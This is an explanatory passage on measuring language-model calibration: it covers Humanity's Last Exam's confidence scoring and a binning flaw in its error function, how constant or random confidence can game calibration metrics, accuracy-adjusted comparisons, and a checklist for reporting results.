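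Abstaining improves accuracy only if the model abstains more often on questions it would get wrong. The 30-billion-parameter model could correctly answer about 8% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts. Across ten accuracy targets from 0 to 90%, its accuracy on the questions it answered was an average of 37 percentage points below the target. The shortfall would have been about the same if it had abstained at random.

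## Comparing systems and reporting the result

### How Humanity's Last Exam scores confidence

The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) lists a calibration error next to most models' accuracy, so it is a useful case for examining what readers can learn from a reported calibration error. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the test. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

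The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A separate judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the final answer, compares it with the official one, and records the stated confidence. If the response contains no confidence, the judge enters 100. The version of the test for the British government's evaluation software, UK Government BEIS's *Humanity’s Last Exam*, has the same rule.

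Some of the measured error comes from the questions. In an audit of 200 questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. If every disagreement meant a wrong official answer, a model that was always right and always certain would have a measured calibration error of about 15 percentage points.

The organisers also kept only questions that several models had failed, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. This makes those four look overconfident however good their calibration is. If a calibrated model is 90% confident in each of its answers to a large pool of questions, about a tenth of the answers will be wrong. The filter keeps those questions and removes most of the ones the model got right. The four models' calibration errors on HLE range from 83 to 89 points. Comparing them with later models, which played no part in the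 filtering, probably exaggerates how much calibration has improved.

### The bin that nobody counts

HLE's calibration error is a root mean square error, and its organisers took the code from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a published port of that function, which works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence.
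2. Cut the list into bins of 100, adding any remainder to the last bin.
3. In each bin, square the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers.
4. Average the squares, weighted by bin size, and take the square root.

The loop in step 3 stops one bin early. With 2,500 questions, the function makes 25 bins but counts only 24, so the 100 answers with the highest confidence never affect the result. With 100 to 199 questions there is only one bin, and every system gets an error of zero. Chemistry makes up 7% of HLE, or about 175 questions, so this function would rate any model as perfectly calibrated on the chemistry questions alone.

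Published results suggest that HLE's own figures leave out the last bin too. If every bin counts, the root mean square calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports all three numbers for four models. On HLE, o1's average confidence was 93% and its accuracy was 8%, a gap of 85 points, but its calibration error was 83. The errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also smaller than their gaps. Leaving out one bin in 25 would multiply an error of 85 by √(24/25), which gives 83.

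The omission changes these errors by only a few points, but it also lets a system assign 100% to any 100 answers without penalty.

The rule for missing confidence can have a larger effect. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions and still scored 53%, the highest result at that time. Under HLE's rules, a refusal without a stated confidence counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. A model that refused 225 questions this way and was perfectly calibrated on the rest would have an error of about 21 points, or about 29 if the last bin were counted. If the model instead wrote "0%" when it refused, its error would be near zero.

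### The figures, and what a constant would score

Scale Labs last updated its *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) leaderboard in September 2026. The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The second has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points. Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place with an accuracy of 46.1%, has no calibration error listed. The table also includes named models from the HLE paper and from Han and colleagues. Its last column gives the approximate calibration error each model would have if it gave the same answers but always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

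| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, first | 54.8% | 39 | 5 |
| Leaderboard, second | 46.5% | 20 | 5 |
| Leaderboard, third | 46.4% | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 4 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 2 |

The last column follows from the bin size. If all the reports are identical, each bin holds 100 more or less arbitrary answers. For a model with accuracy p, the share of right answers in a bin has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 5.0 points when p is 54.8%, so the root mean square gap is also about 5 points. A developer would need to know only the model's accuracy to get this result.

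This calculation shows only what is possible under the metric. None of these models can have given its own accuracy as its confidence every time, because their errors were all 20 points or more.

A constant also has no advantage here over a model that is calibrated and informative. The squared error behaves much like the equal-size version of Hartline and colleagues' truthful measure because the bins have equal size. A calibrated model with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have an error of about 4 points, slightly below the constant's 5. The constant does so well on HLE because real models are far from calibrated.

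Han and colleagues tried another uninformative strategy, replacing each model's confidence with a random number from 0 to 100, which gave errors of 36 for o3 and 45 for o1. o3's actual error was 34, not significantly better than random, and the other three models did much worse than random. o3's error was well below its predecessors' because its confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole range, but that confidence still had little visible relation to accuracy. Random confidence would give the current top entry an error of a little under 30. Its actual error of 39 is worse than that, while the second entry's error of 20 is better than random.

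Even so, a user can't tell from an error of 39 how informative the top entry's confidence is. The model could be assigning about 95% to every answer, or it could be assigning 100% to every right answer and 58% to every wrong one, which would let a user separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Both patterns give an error of 39 at this accuracy, but the first has a Brier score of about 0.41 and the second 0.15.

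Calibration error also depends on the prompt. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 got 97% right, but its calibration error was 24 points because it was often underconfident. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9 points and accuracy hardly changed. o3's output never included the explanations, but it no longer contained confidence values below 50%.

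### Should a comparison adjust for accuracy?

The second and third entries on the leaderboard have almost the same accuracy but errors of 20 and 51, so accuracy can't account for the difference. Most comparisons involve systems whose accuracy differs more. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of calibration. If two models always state 100% confidence, and one gets 90% right while the other gets 50% right, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.10 and 0.50. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, even though both express confidence in the same way.

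To see how often this matters, they compared eight pairs of openly available models or settings on five sets of questions. Some pairs differed in size, others in how much the model reasoned before answering. Across the 40 comparisons, the differences in accuracy and in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually had the lower ECE.

Yang and colleagues then adjusted for accuracy in three ways:

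- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
- Have both models judge the same pool of candidate answers.

Rankings often reversed. The researchers examined 120 cases, one for each combination of model pair, question set and method of obtaining confidence. The model with the lower ECE stayed ahead under all three adjustments in only 28% of cases. Most of the reversals were also fairly stable when the researchers resampled the questions. They recommend reweighting as the default because it keeps every question and usually agrees with the first method.

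But the correlation alone doesn't prove that the usual comparison is unfair. A model that states 100% and is right 90% of the time is better calibrated than one that states 100% and is right half the time, and it misleads its users less. Yang and colleagues want to isolate how a model's confidence is distributed over its right answers and over its wrong ones. That is useful to know, but it isn't calibration, and an adjustment that holds that distribution fixed can penalise a calibrated model.

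Suppose a perfectly calibrated model outputs 90% on 500 questions and 60% on another 500. Its accuracy is therefore 75%. To compare it with a model that is 50% accurate, the formula gives each right answer a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2.

| Stated confidence | Right and wrong answers | After reweighting | Share right after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
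| 90% | 450 and 50 | 300 and 100 | 75% |
| 60% | 300 and 200 | 200 and 400 | 33% |

The gaps are now 15 and 27 points, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.22. If the other model always states 65%, its ECE is 0.15, so reweighting ranks it ahead of a model that had no calibration error before the adjustment. This reversal comes entirely from reweighting, which divides the odds of a right answer by three at every level of confidence. As a result, only a model that was underconfident before reweighting could have an ECE of zero afterward.

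The method assumes that if the model's accuracy fell, the spread of confidence would stay the same among its right answers and among its wrong ones. This is plausible for a model whose confidence doesn't depend on difficulty, but a calibrated model becomes less confident on harder questions even when it gets them right. Han and colleagues' results suggest that o3 did too. Its confidence averaged 84% on GSM8k, where almost all its answers were right. On HLE, its confidence averaged 55% and had little relation to correctness, so its average confidence in its right answers there was probably not much above 55%.

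Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong can fail in the same way. Suppose one model always states 90%, another always states 60%, both are calibrated, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 54% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so each model is right on 93% of the questions kept. The first then appears to be off by 3 points and the second by 33. The adjustment makes two calibrated models look very different, and it favours the more accurate one. Real models often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

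A common pool of candidate answers avoids this problem, because both models forecast the same events and nobody selects or weights the cases by outcome. A calibrated model has an expected gap of zero at every confidence level. However, judging a list of answers is a different task from rating one's own, and a model may favour the answers it wrote. Yang and colleagues treat this method as just a diagnostic, but it is the only one of the three that doesn't penalise calibrated models.

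The same test applies to the Balanced Brier Score, which Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) propose for text classification in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. They argue that when a classifier is very accurate, its many right answers hide severe miscalibration on its errors, so their score balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. But a calibrated model that states 90% has to be wrong a tenth of the time, and it states 90% for each of those errors too. If the right and wrong answers in a bin have equal total weight, the best constant report for that bin is 50%, however often the answers are right. Such a score can help an evaluator study a model's mistakes, but it would be a poor target for honest confidence.

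### A reporting list

No single number rules out every form of gaming, but an evaluator can report a few that are hard to game at the same time. For example, suppose the 1,000 invented forecasts used earlier are a language model's stated confidence in its own answers, 426 of which were right. The entries about questions, prompts and training are also invented.

| What to report | Example | Gaming it exposes |
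|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 42.6% | Giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence |
| How the evaluator chose the questions, and how many the system answered | 1,000, drawn at random from a fixed pool before testing; all answered | Adding easy questions or skipping hard ones |
| How and when the system stated its confidence | One prompt, fixed in advance; no outcomes revealed until the end | Searching for a flattering prompt; repairing the record as outcomes arrive |
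| Brier score, beside the score for always stating the base rate | 0.154 against 0.245 | Hiding information |
| Calibration error, with its binning rule and noise floor | ECE of 0.053 with five equal-width bins; about 0.02 from chance alone | Choosing the bins that give the lowest error |
| Separation: how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 84% | Lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike |
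| Spread of the reports | 40% of them below 20%, 15% from 20% to 40%, 5% from 40% to 60%, 15% from 60% to 80%, 25% above 80% | Stating nearly the same confidence every time |
| Whether anyone trained or selected the system on these scores | No training on confidence; one version tested | Fitting the metric instead of improving the beliefs |

Replacing every confidence with the model's average would lower the ECE to 0.011 but raise the Brier score to 0.245. Separation would drop to 50%, and the confidences would have no spread. A user with the earlier 80% threshold earns 50 by acting on the answers in the top bin, but would earn nothing if every answer had the average confidence, because they would never act.

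Using a truthful measure instead of ECE would not reveal this change. The averaged two-bin error also falls, from about 0.0007 to 0.0001, because the original reports were miscalibrated and the constant is nearly right on average. The evaluator therefore needs the Brier score and the separation figure with any calibration measure.

Those two figures can also mislead. Halving every confidence makes the reports badly wrong but leaves separation at 84%, and only the Brier score and the calibration error get worse. A model that answers "Unknown" to everything with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, but always reporting the base rate would score just as well in that case, and the model's accuracy of zero reveals the strategy.

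Müller and colleagues publish calibration plots alongside ECE because ECE can stay low when confidence has collapsed to a few values. A histogram of the reported probabilities also makes such a collapse obvious.

The last row of the table relies on what the developer reports. Training on a proper score can make confidence more informative, so it isn't gaming in itself. But a developer who picks the best of 20 versions by ECE should say so and test the chosen version on new questions. HLE's questions are public, so its organisers separately list models released after the test and keep a private set of questions to check for overfitting. Scale Labs doesn't currently publish results on that set.

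The HLE evaluators already have a grade and a stated confidence for each answer, so they could easily publish most of the missing figures, including Brier scores, separation and histograms, without running any model again.
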